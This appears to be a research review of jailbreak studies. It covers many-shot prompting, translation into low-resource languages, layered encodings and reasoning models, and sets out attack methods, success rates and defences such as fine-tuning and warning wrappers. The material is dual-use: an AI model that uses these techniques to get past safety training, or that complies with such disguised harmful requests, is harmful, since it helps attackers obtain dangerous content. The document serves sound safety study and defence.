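Arora and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on artificial data and found that the larger ones needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. Howe and colleagues found the reverse with their classifiers. Neither experiment used a chat model that refuses harmful requests, so it is hard to say which result applies better to such models.

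### A training defense that flattened the curve

A later experiment in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) contradicts the finding that training can't change the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery first confirmed that the attack followed a power law on Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply, and others were ordinary conversations and harmless in-context learning tasks.

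The training nearly eliminated successful attacks. With the longest prompts, which held 28 or 48 examples, one judge model marked 44%, 29% and 21% of the original model's replies as inappropriate on three sets of harmful questions. After training, it marked 2%, 1% and 4%. Insults fell from 96% to none. On three of the four test sets, adding examples no longer made the undesirable reply more likely. On the fourth it still did, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate the attack would start working again at around 256 examples, about four times as many as they could fit.

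The model kept its general ability to learn from examples. It performed as well as before on a task it could only work out from the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. This is evidence that developers can block many-shot prompting without weakening in-context learning. However, judge models preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations.

Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded because their training data included attacks with unfamiliar labels for the two speakers. Prompt length is another possible reason. They trained on prompts with up to 49 harmful examples and tested on no more than 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30. Only Anil and colleagues therefore tested attacks that went well beyond the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery's result is also limited to one small model and 8,192 tokens.

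The two studies also differed on the effect of changing the speaker labels. Ackerman and Panickssery removed the special markers that tell a model which words are the user's and which are its own, so the attacker had to label the speakers some other way. Without extra training, this cut inappropriate replies to 1% or less on all three sets of harmful questions, although the attack still produced insults 73% of the time. In the tests on Claude 2.0, changing the labels seemed to make the attack slightly *more* effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model had trouble parsing the unfamiliar labels. If so, the protection depends partly on the model being weak and may fade as models improve.

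### Putting a warning around the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tested two ways of changing the prompt before it reached the model. The more successful one placed a warning before and after the user's text, telling the model that the question might be an attempt to trick it. For attacks with 205 examples, this lowered the success rate on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. Adding 20 examples of refusals to the start of the prompt lowered it only to 54%.

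A few sentences of warning outweighed 205 harmful exchanges while 20 refusals barely mattered, which is odd if the model is simply weighing examples. It seems that Claude 2.0 could recognize the attack when prompted to look for it. In that case, a model that follows instructions better might gain more from the warning, which would offset some of the added risk from better in-context learning. Nobody has tested this across model sizes. The 2% figure shows that a prompt-based defense can work, but Anil and colleagues left open how often the warning would make the model refuse harmless requests.

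### Harmful examples or sheer length?

According to the in-context-learning explanation, many-shot attacks succeed because of the harmful examples in the prompt. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* by changing the text that filled the prompt. They used Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, 50 clearly harmful requests and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They measured success rates instead of negative log-likelihoods.

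They first varied the number of examples in prompts of the same length by using longer or shorter exchanges. Success depended mainly on prompt length, not the number of examples. They then replaced the harmful exchanges with harmless ones, which worked about as well, and better on the Llama models. On several models, ordinary prose, meaningless text and a single repeated exchange also matched or beat varied harmful examples.

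Harmless exchanges could still work through in-context learning, since they might teach the model to answer every question. The effect of meaningless text is harder to explain this way, because the text contains no pattern of answering. Kim and colleagues conclude that long prompts make safety behavior less consistent regardless of their content. This is possibly because safety training uses mostly short conversations. If so, it is another case of mismatched generalization, with length as the unfamiliar feature.

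The curve also had a different shape. With some instructions at the top of the prompt, success was high for fairly short prompts, dropped as they grew, and rose again near the maximum length, whereas a power law implies steady improvement. The two findings could both be true, because a particular harmful reply can become more likely while the model also becomes more likely to refuse or to write nonsense. But the dip means that a power law fitted to short prompts might predict success rates badly for long ones.

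In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues instructed the models to play a role. When they used a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted harmful examples until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The results with filler text may therefore show that long prompts strengthen a role-play jailbreak, not that length alone defeats safety training.

Evidence from Claude 2.0 also suggests that prompt length alone was not enough. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content, the attack failed with examples drawn only from the discrimination category but worked with examples from every category except deception. Kim and colleagues found that topic made little difference on the models they tested, and suggest that the way the two teams collected their examples may explain the disagreement.

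Their most useful comparison is between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples raised the attack success rate and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning predicts. After tuning, harmful examples worked less well and harmless ones worked better. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. The tuned model may have learned to resist long runs of harmful exchanges without becoming safer after other kinds of long text.

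In-context learning probably explains much of the attack's effect on Claude 2.0 and on models without safety training. For the tuned open models, a gap in safety training on long prompts seems at least as important. If in-context learning is the cause, models that learn better from context should be more vulnerable unless developers find a defense. Vulnerability caused by prompt length should instead depend on how well safety training covers long prompts, so a more capable model need not be more vulnerable. However, Kim and colleagues report that larger Llama models were more vulnerable to meaningless text, although the models came from two separate releases.

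### Newer models

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. No developer appears to have published results showing how many-shot success changes with the number of examples on a current frontier model, and no later public study repeats the size comparison within the Claude 2.0 family. The closest thing to a recent test is *100 AI Models against IICL attack* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI. It included many-shot prompting among five comparison attacks, whose success rates ranged from 1.1% to 6.7% on a subset of models released since 2023. Such low rates could result from a much smaller exponent, but also from an unchanged exponent and a higher starting point, which a longer prompt could still overcome.

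## Translated requests from 2023 to 2026

A harmful request in a language that a model only partly understands works much like a request in cipher. Developers could train a model to refuse all requests in an obscure cipher, but they can't simply do the same for a language such as Zulu, because they want their models to understand it.

### Zulu, Hmong and the June 2023 GPT-4

Yong and colleagues translated the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages with Google Translate and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They used no other trick. They then translated the replies back into English and labeled them by hand. The last column below is calculated from their results and leaves out unclear replies.

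| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Thai | 10% | 86% | 4% | 11% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |

Of the requests, 79% got an answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the first four in the table). That share was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of training text and 11% for four languages other than English with a lot of it.

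The last column is a rough estimate of how often the model complied when it understood a request. Attacks succeeded much less often in Hmong than in Zulu, but GPT-4 hardly ever refused in Hmong, and its clear replies were usually harmful. A model with better Hmong and no extra safety training might have answered most of the requests, assuming it would have complied with the ones GPT-4 misunderstood as often as GPT-4 did with the rest.

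Many of the unclear replies only named the language or translated the request into English. In others, GPT-4 misread the request, for example by treating a hacking script as a theater script. Google Translate may have introduced some of these mistakes, but Yong and colleagues did not check which program was responsible. Even the harmful answers were less detailed than those GPT-4 gave to the AIM role-play prompt in English, so weak language skills also seem to have lowered their quality.

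The attack therefore needed a capable model. It worked best in languages that GPT-4 could answer in but had not learned to refuse in. Yong and colleagues tested only one model, so their evidence for this comes from comparing languages.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared models in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, using MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. Vicuna 7B, an open model with no specific safety tuning, gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests in English but only 23% in Bengali. Safe replies also fell, from 38% in English to 2% in Bengali, while irrelevant or incoherent replies rose from 5% to 75%. The model gave fewer harmful answers in Bengali mainly because its Bengali was poor.

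Deng and colleagues also put the AIM prompt in front of the translated requests. With AIM in English, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 81% of requests, averaged over the nine languages. When they translated AIM as well, the rate dropped to 59%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. They suspect the model no longer fully understood the role it was supposed to play.

### Has translation stopped working?

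The first comparison of successive models comes from the same 2023 study. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 10.2% of plain translated requests, and GPT-4 to 6.0%. The rate fell from 28.3% to 12.7% in Bengali and from 18.1% to 5.1% in Thai. In Javanese it rose from 8.6% to 11.4%, or from 27 to 36 of the 315 requests, which is a small enough rise to be chance. Better understanding of Javanese is not an obvious explanation, because GPT-4 gave slightly more unusable replies in the language than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

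For later models, the closest match to the original test is in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* by Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025). They sent the AdvBench requests to GPT-4o, among other models, in ten languages. Four of these languages also appear in the study by Yong and colleagues:

| Language | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.3% | 0.8% |
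| Arabic | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 0.2% |

In Bengali, harmful answers fell from 69 to four. Yong and colleagues labeled replies by hand, while Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o itself as the judge, but this difference is unlikely to account for such a large drop. Some gap between languages may remain, however. On 200 HarmBench requests, GPT-4o gave 16 harmful answers in Bengali and eight in English.

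None of the four low-resource languages from 2023 is in that table. Zulu does appear in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* by Marx and Dunaiski (2026), which also covers Afrikaans, Swahili and Xhosa. They tested seven commercial models, several of them small and old by 2026, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. With plain translated requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language. Its highest rate was in Zulu, at 17.4%, or about eight requests.

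That is far below the 53% for Zulu on the June 2023 GPT-4. Marx and Dunaiski took their requests from MultiJail instead of AdvBench and kept only the 47 with the best machine translations. Good translations should have helped the attack, if anything, so the decline in Zulu is probably real. English was still the safest language for every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant with so few requests.

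Marx and Dunaiski's evidence for a decline is mistaken. They compare their Swahili results with the 83.49% rate that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but that rate comes from the test that added the AIM prompt. Without AIM, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 7.9% of the Swahili requests, so the new results show no clear improvement in Swahili. DeepSeek-V3's rate was higher, at 13.0%.

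MultiJail results for OpenAI's models don't show a steady decline either. Averaged over English and the nine translations, the rate of unsafe responses in 2023 was 9.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.5% for GPT-4. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. These later models are small, and the paper's judge counted a refusal that leaked some useful detail as unsafe, so the results support only the conclusion that small models had roughly caught up with the GPT-4 of 2023.

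These studies are difficult to compare over time because the requests, the languages or the scoring change along with the models. The evidence for a decline is strongest for Bengali and Zulu on large commercial models. Any trend is hard to see where the plain rate was already below 10%, as in Swahili.

### Missing refusals in small open models

Small open models still rarely refuse in little-used languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 AdvBench requests into 17 languages and tested them on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The requests succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B about 8% of the time on average in English and four other major languages, but 97% of the time in Zulu, 98% in Scots Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba.

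Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success, after filtering out very short replies and those in the wrong language. An off-topic answer in fluent Zulu would therefore have counted. This rule could have a very large effect on the results. For Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili, they report a success rate of 96%, whereas Atil and colleagues, who counted only replies that their judge marked unsafe, report 36% on requests from the same collection. The higher figures are best read as measures of how rarely these models refuse rather than how often they help.

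To find out why models fail to refuse, Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's internal activity. A classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers scored at least 0.85, even where the models often failed to refuse. The models' internal activity evidently contained some information about the harm that did not lead to a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the scores dropped towards 0.5 in the later layers of the network, so the models may not represent the harm in those languages at all.

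Better language skills might fix the second problem but would not alone make a model refuse. Zulu could end up like Swahili, where the model has the information and answers anyway.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the same missing link in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, also in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first took a model's average internal state for harmful English requests and subtracted its average for safe ones. The difference, *r*(English), is a direction that they treat as the model's refusal signal. They then calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how far it points the English way:

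*retained signal = r(language) · r(English) / r(English) · r(English)*

The dots stand for dot products, which are large when two directions are similar. A language that shifts the model exactly as English does scores 100%, and one that shifts it in an unrelated direction scores 0%. For directly translated requests, eleven of twelve combinations of model and language scored below 10%, and six of those were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the requests to suit local culture changed most of these scores only slightly.

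Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase, rather than measuring attack success, because they considered automatic judges unreliable in these languages. The average probability was only about 1%. It was higher in Hausa (3.6%) than in Swahili (0.2%), even though Hausa retained almost none of the English signal in any model. The internal measure is therefore a poor guide to which languages get refusals. Some models also wrote corrupted Amharic or drifted into other languages, which would lower the refusal probability whether or not they recognized the harm.

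Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so at least one failure was not due to poor language skills. Oppong and colleagues say that models of this size get no explicit safety training in African languages. If refusals depend on safety training in the language of the request, one would expect them to be missing here. Their results provide little evidence about larger models.

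### Separating the model, the language and the request

The statistical model in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. The paper treats language models as the pupils and harmful requests as the questions, and counts a safe reply as correct.

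The full model is:

*chance of a safe reply = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])*

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- **θ** is the model's general safety.
- **δ** is how much safer or less safe that model is in a particular language.
- **β** is how hard it is to handle the request safely in English.
- **γ** is the difficulty that a language adds for every model and request.
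- **τ** is the extra difficulty of one request in one language.
- **α** is how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. In English, where the three language terms are zero by definition, the chance of a safe reply is σ(2), or 88%. Suppose Bengali adds a difficulty of 0.5 for every model, and this model has a further weakness in Bengali of 0.5 (δ = −0.5). The chance then falls to σ(1), or 73%. If the request is also unusually hard in Bengali, with a τ of 1, the chance falls to 50%.

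The Stanford University researchers who ran the study could estimate these terms because they sent every request to many models in every language. If all the models do worse on most requests in Bengali, the fit raises γ. If only one model does worse, its δ falls, and if all the models do worse on only one request, τ rises for that request. Several combinations of values could still fit the data equally well, so the researchers held τ close to zero for 40 requests that seemed to behave similarly in all languages, and assumed in the fit that most other values of τ were small too.

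The study collected ten replies to each MultiJail request from each of 61 configurations. These configurations were 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most run at four levels of randomness, so they amount to far fewer than 61 independent tests.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of Anthropic's five. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models were closer to the conventional expectation that English is safest, and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

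Misunderstanding seems to explain little of Grok's lower rate of harmful replies in other languages. The researchers found signs of incomprehension in only about 2% of replies across English and three low-resource languages. Even in Javanese, correcting for incomprehension raised the harmful rate only from 15.4% to 16.1%. Every developer's models faced the same requests in the same languages, so the different patterns probably have more to do with how each company trained its models than with the languages.

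The request-specific term, τ, also revealed translation errors in the benchmark. A request about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated into Bengali as one about warming a car. Models had little reason to refuse that, and the judge marked more than half of the replies unsafe. Such errors produced some of the most extreme values of τ, but overall translation quality explained only about 1% of its variation. High values were more common for concrete subjects such as theft and weapons than for discrimination. Native speakers thought some accurate translations sounded less threatening in their language or referred to something foreign to their culture.

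The method gives a model the same credit for failing to understand a request as for refusing it, so θ and δ mix understanding with compliance. This limitation matters for capability-gated attacks. It is a minor problem for Grok, which rarely fails to understand requests, but it could be a serious one for a small model in Zulu.

### Elaborate attacks in other languages

Atil and colleagues tested six models and concluded that high-resource languages are safer than low-resource ones for plain requests but more vulnerable when the request is combined with either of two other jailbreaks. One rewrites the request as a logical formula, and the other combines rules against refusing with a machine-optimized string of text. The table shows their HarmBench results for the second jailbreak on four of the models, with English first and Bengali second in each pair.

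| Model | Plain request | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% / 44.5% | 99.0% / 85.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% / 54.0% | 94.5% / 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% / 38.0% | 47.5% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% / 8.0% | 15.0% / 82.0% |

The reversal appears only in the two small models. For Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, the optimized prompt widened the gap in the usual direction. An elaborate prompt is harder to understand, so the small models may have failed to follow it in Bengali, while the larger models may have followed it but had less training in refusing such prompts in Bengali than in English. If so, the combined attack needs a capable model even where plain translation no longer works.

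Another possible explanation for GPT-4o's low English rate is that OpenAI trained against the English version of the attack, which was already public. The logic attack, by contrast, succeeded on GPT-4o about as often in English (61%) as in Bengali (63%).

Marx and Dunaiski found that spreading a request over several turns worked much better than plain translation, but translating the multi-turn conversations did not make them more effective. When they replayed 55 conversations that had worked as jailbreaks in English, the average success rate was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. The models also produced more gibberish in Zulu and Xhosa.

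Native speakers who corrected the opening message and then continued the conversation themselves raised the rates to 62% in Zulu and 58% in Xhosa. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that bad translations had been making the attack less effective. However, human testers also raised the rate from 73% to 88% in English, where there was nothing to translate. The whole improvement might come from people adapting to what the model has just written, which a replayed script can't do. The human testers also worked with only three of the seven models.

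### Language skill or safety training?

Atil and colleagues tested six models in ten languages and found that models gave fewer harmful answers in languages where they did better on ordinary tasks (a rank correlation of −0.70). Developers probably also do more safety training in the languages their models know best, so this correlation does not show that language skill makes models safer.

The larger of two Qwen2.5 models gave fewer harmful answers in Bengali but more in Swahili. On AdvBench, the rate in Bengali fell from 27.7% for the 7B model to 1.5% for the 14B model, while the rate in Swahili rose from 36.2% to 44.8%. The Swahili rate rose more on HarmBench, from 17.0% to 39.5%. If vulnerability rises and then falls as a model gets better at a language, Qwen2.5 might be past the peak in Bengali but not in Swahili. Atil and colleagues did not report how many replies were unusable, which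 would help to test this explanation, and they had no Swahili speaker to check the judge.

Experiments that change only the training are more informative. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 short examples in English and the nine MultiJail languages. About 30% dealt with unsafe requests, and the rest were ordinary questions and answers. The rate of harmful answers to translated requests fell from 10.2% to 4.0% without the AIM prompt, and from 80.9% to 60.0% with it. Five hundred short examples can hardly have taught the model much Bengali or Swahili, so the improvement must have come mostly from the safety training.

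This training made the model worse at ordinary tasks. When Deng and colleagues used only safety examples, its accuracy on two multilingual tests of ordinary ability was 35%, compared with 47% when they used none. They suspect this happened because the refusals in their data were too brief and uniform.

Their results for SeaLLM-v2, a 7-billion-parameter model built for Southeast Asian languages, suggest that such gains can be limited to the languages a model is built for. Its harmful rate was 4.4% in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, compared with 5.1% and 11.4% for GPT-4. In Bengali and Swahili, from outside the region, its rate was 26.0% and 30.5%. SeaLLM's developers had also given it more ordinary training in the regional languages, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

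Safety training can also carry over to languages it did not include. In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B Chat in six languages. At each step, their method disturbs the model's internal activity in the way most likely to produce a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse anyway. They then trained it on ordinary conversations to preserve its other abilities.

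The better of their two versions cut the average attack success rate over nine languages by 75%, but from a low base, from 4.1% to 1.0%. The rate also fell in the three languages that were not in the training, from 5.5% to 2.0% in Mandarin, 5.9% to 0.1% in Greek and 5.8% to 0.4% in Vietnamese. The same training in English alone helped less overall and raised the rates in English, Spanish and Mandarin.

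Dunca and colleagues provide little evidence about low-resource languages. The rates for Swahili and Amharic were already 0.5% and 0.4% before the training, and the automatic grader was inaccurate in both. Llama 2 may also have been too weak in these languages to give harmful answers. Deng and colleagues had found that 38% of its replies to Swahili requests were unusable.

The decline on large commercial models is due far more to lower compliance than to any change in understanding. The June 2023 GPT-4 already gave clear replies to 94% of the Bengali requests, so a change in understanding could not have made GPT-4o much safer in that language. In Zulu, better understanding alone should have raised the success rate from 53% towards 76%, the share of clear replies that were harmful. If the later rates below 10% are comparable, compliance must have fallen enough to outweigh any gain in understanding.

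Safety training is the most likely reason, since a few hundred examples had a large effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Language skill may have contributed indirectly by helping refusals learned in English carry over to Bengali and Zulu. To find out how much language skill contributed, researchers would need to know which languages each developer's safety data covered.

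## Tests of models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Users can often switch this off or ask for more of it, and more reasoning can make a model somewhat more skilled without changing its weights. This makes it easier to separate the effects of skill from those of safety training, because size and pretraining can't explain a difference in results between the settings.

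A model's reasoning could help the attacker or the defender. Once a model has spelled out a coded request in plain words, it may recognize the harm and refuse, as o1 did in OpenAI's ROT13 example. But reasoning can also help it decode requests it would otherwise have garbled, and gives it more room to compose a useful answer. Zhu and colleagues found that longer thinking reduced the average jailbreak tax on Opus 4.6. In the U × C × Q model, reasoning should therefore raise understanding and competence, while its effect on compliance is uncertain. OpenAI's safety report on o1 describes substantial benefits from a chain of thought but also greater risks from "heightened intelligence".

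### More computation per answer

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini used for each answer by requesting more or less reasoning. They did not train the models against the attacks.

Many of the experiments used mathematics problems in place of harmful requests. The model had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer multiplied by seven. These tasks make it clear whether an attack worked, but they test whether a model follows the instruction to ignore the marked text, not whether it refuses to help with a crime.

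The attacks included many-shot prompting and the use of a second language model, which revised its attack up to 25 times. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but when the attacker's effort was held fixed, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer.

When the attacker used many-shot prompting to make the model answer with seven times the correct result, the attack's success first rose and then fell as the model reasoned more. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with very little computation couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. If so, this is the same rise and fall as Attack A's in the simple model, and it appeared in a single language model when only the amount of reasoning changed.

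Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the most damaging tenth of the replies to each request. More reasoning almost always made the models safer. The researchers report one score for all 35 jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show whether the effect differed between encoded requests and role-play.

However, more reasoning made little difference against the second language model, which needed only a few attempts at every level of computation. Many-shot prompting succeeded less than 5% of the time on ordinary harmful requests and up to 25% of the time on requests phrased in the past tense, and extra computation did not clearly help there either.

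Zaremba and colleagues attribute these exceptions to ambiguity. The attacking model often removed the harmful purpose from a request, leaving a general question that OpenAI's rules might allow. The grader compared the answer with the original request, so it could still mark the answer harmful. On this view the model followed its rules, but the exceptions still matter because an attacker who gets useful information has succeeded.

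Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, then tried those prompts on the other four levels.

| Requested level of reasoning | Average attempts per success | Success of the 80 prompts found at other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 11.0 | 36% |
| Second | 16.8 | 30% |
| Third | 15.6 | 21% |
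| Fourth | 15.9 | 20% |
| Highest | 22.6 | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, with almost no change in between. The last column probably exaggerates the benefit of more reasoning, because the prompts tried on the lowest level may have been stronger. They had all beaten a model that was reasoning more, while those tried on the highest level had all beaten one that was reasoning less.

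Attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most computation than on typical ones, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. In a related result, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that an internal refusal signal in Qwen3-14B weakened as the model reasoned for longer about an unrelated, harmless puzzle. This resembles the earlier proposal to add strain without disguising the request, although length alone might have the same effect. Either way, reasoning seems more likely to help when it is about the request itself.

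### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

The o1 models had an advantage over many reasoning models because OpenAI had trained them to think about its safety rules. OpenAI calls this method deliberative alignment. It starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data. OpenAI puts the relevant rules in the model's instructions and collects examples in which the model reasons about them before answering. It then trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the instructions, so the model has to recall them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward good decisions, as judged by another model that can see the rules.

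In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 resisted the StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also did well at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it had not simply learned to refuse more. OpenAI says the training carried over to unfamiliar situations, but its announcement gives no separate figures for encoded or multilingual requests.

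A useful test would be to send encoded requests to the finished model and to the model this process starts from, which can reason but has had no safety training. If both decoded the requests equally well, any difference in their answers would come from the safety training.

The results of OpenAI's tests are now mostly of historical interest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that people had designed the jailbreaks in those tests against models without this training, and he expected new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports that an attack using layered codes succeeded on 84.8% of a set of difficult requests with o1-mini and 80.8% with the later o4-mini. The attacker could try many codes on each request, so these rates are not comparable with OpenAI's. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes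 unsafe behavior in models with this kind of training to the base model, which suggests that the training doesn't completely replace what the model learned earlier.

### Layered codes with reasoning on and off

*Three Minds, One Legend* also includes one of the few comparisons of encoded requests with reasoning on and off. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack's success rate rose and then fell in both modes as layers of encoding were added. It peaked at two layers without reasoning and at three with reasoning, and the peak with reasoning was higher, at just over 65%. Reasoning may have helped the model refuse requests with only one layer, but it made the attack more successful from two layers onwards.

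Because both curves come from the same model, they are better evidence of a link between skill and the height of the peak than the comparisons in the bijection learning study. However, they cover only one model and 125 requests.

Better decoding explains why the peak moved to harder codes, but not the rise towards it. With reasoning on, Claude recovered 98% of requests with one layer, 99% with two and 92% with three. It answered 1.6%, 53.6% and 65.6% of all requests, respectively. Dividing the answers by the recoveries gives rough compliance rates of 2%, 54% and 72%, so the second layer made Claude far more compliant without making the requests harder to recover. Handa and colleagues found a similar jump in GPT-4o when they added a second layer. Evidently, a model can recover the plain words without judging them as it would if the user had typed them.

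The selection of requests probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers started with 1,583 requests and kept 125 that o4-mini had not answered in any of several single codes. The low success rate with one layer is therefore partly a result of the selection, at least for o4-mini and perhaps for Claude. The selection matters less for the comparison between reasoning on and off, which used the same requests in both settings.

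Before this selection, o4-mini had decoded about 98% or more of the requests in eight of the nine single codes and answered between 16% and 27%, depending on the code. This supports the idea that a model can be good at decoding a simple code and still refuse harmful requests written in it. But 81% of the requests succeeded in at least one of the nine codes, so an attacker who tried every code would have succeeded much more often than the rate for any single code suggests.

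### Plain requests with reasoning on and off

Most other comparisons use requests in ordinary language, which even small models can usually understand. Reasoning can't improve that understanding much, so these tests mainly show how it affects compliance and answer quality.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models are convenient for these tests because their reasoning can be turned on or off. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes on requests from two standard collections. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) covers larger versions, using about 2,000 requests from a different collection. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

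| Model | Study | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Latif and colleagues | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Latif and colleagues | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Latif and colleagues | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | Latif and colleagues | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 32.3% | 35.6% |
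| Qwen3 32B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Reasoning made the answers more harmful at every size, although the increase for the 8B model in the study by Latif and colleagues could be due to chance. Within each study, the larger models were mostly safer than the smaller ones, but the increase in harm from reasoning didn't consistently shrink with size, and it was greatest in the largest model.

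*The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that jailbreak attacks succeeded more often with reasoning on in almost every model tested. For the commercial models, the researchers reused attacks that had worked on open models and did not search for the prompts that would work best in each mode. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles and found that the best style for each Qwen3 model succeeded 93% to 95% of the time without reasoning and 98% to 99% with it. The rates without reasoning were already so high that reasoning had little room to raise them.

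A change in answer quality could explain some of these results, because a judge may be more likely to call a detailed answer harmful. It probably isn't the full explanation, because Ri and colleagues scored only refusals and still found more compliance in three of their four models. They generated 32 replies to each prompt in each mode, and the majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of request. When reasoning did change the decision, the change was often in the wrong direction.

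Their analysis of individual sentences suggests why it didn't have a larger effect. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought switched between leaning towards refusing and leaning towards answering. Most of these switches had no measurable effect on the final decision. When a switch did have an effect, the decision nearly always moved in the same direction as the text, so genuine deliberation seems to be rare but possible.

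A model's robustness also depends on whether the attacker can read its reasoning. When Latif and colleagues counted harmful content in the chain of thought as well as in the answer, switching reasoning on raised the unsafe rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, more than it did for answers alone. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made small open models, including Qwen3, more robust if the attacker couldn't see it and less robust if the attacker could.

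Wu, Xiang and colleagues varied the length of hidden reasoning, whereas the table compares reasoning with none, so their finding that longer reasoning helps may not contradict the table. Short reasoning could be worse than none even if longer reasoning is better than short reasoning. Differences between the attacks may also explain why the results seem to disagree.

### Harm that the model has to infer

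A model may need to reason even when the user's language is clear. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. They spread the parts of each request through a long document and ended with a neutral instruction to put the information together, then compared this with stating the request outright in the same document.

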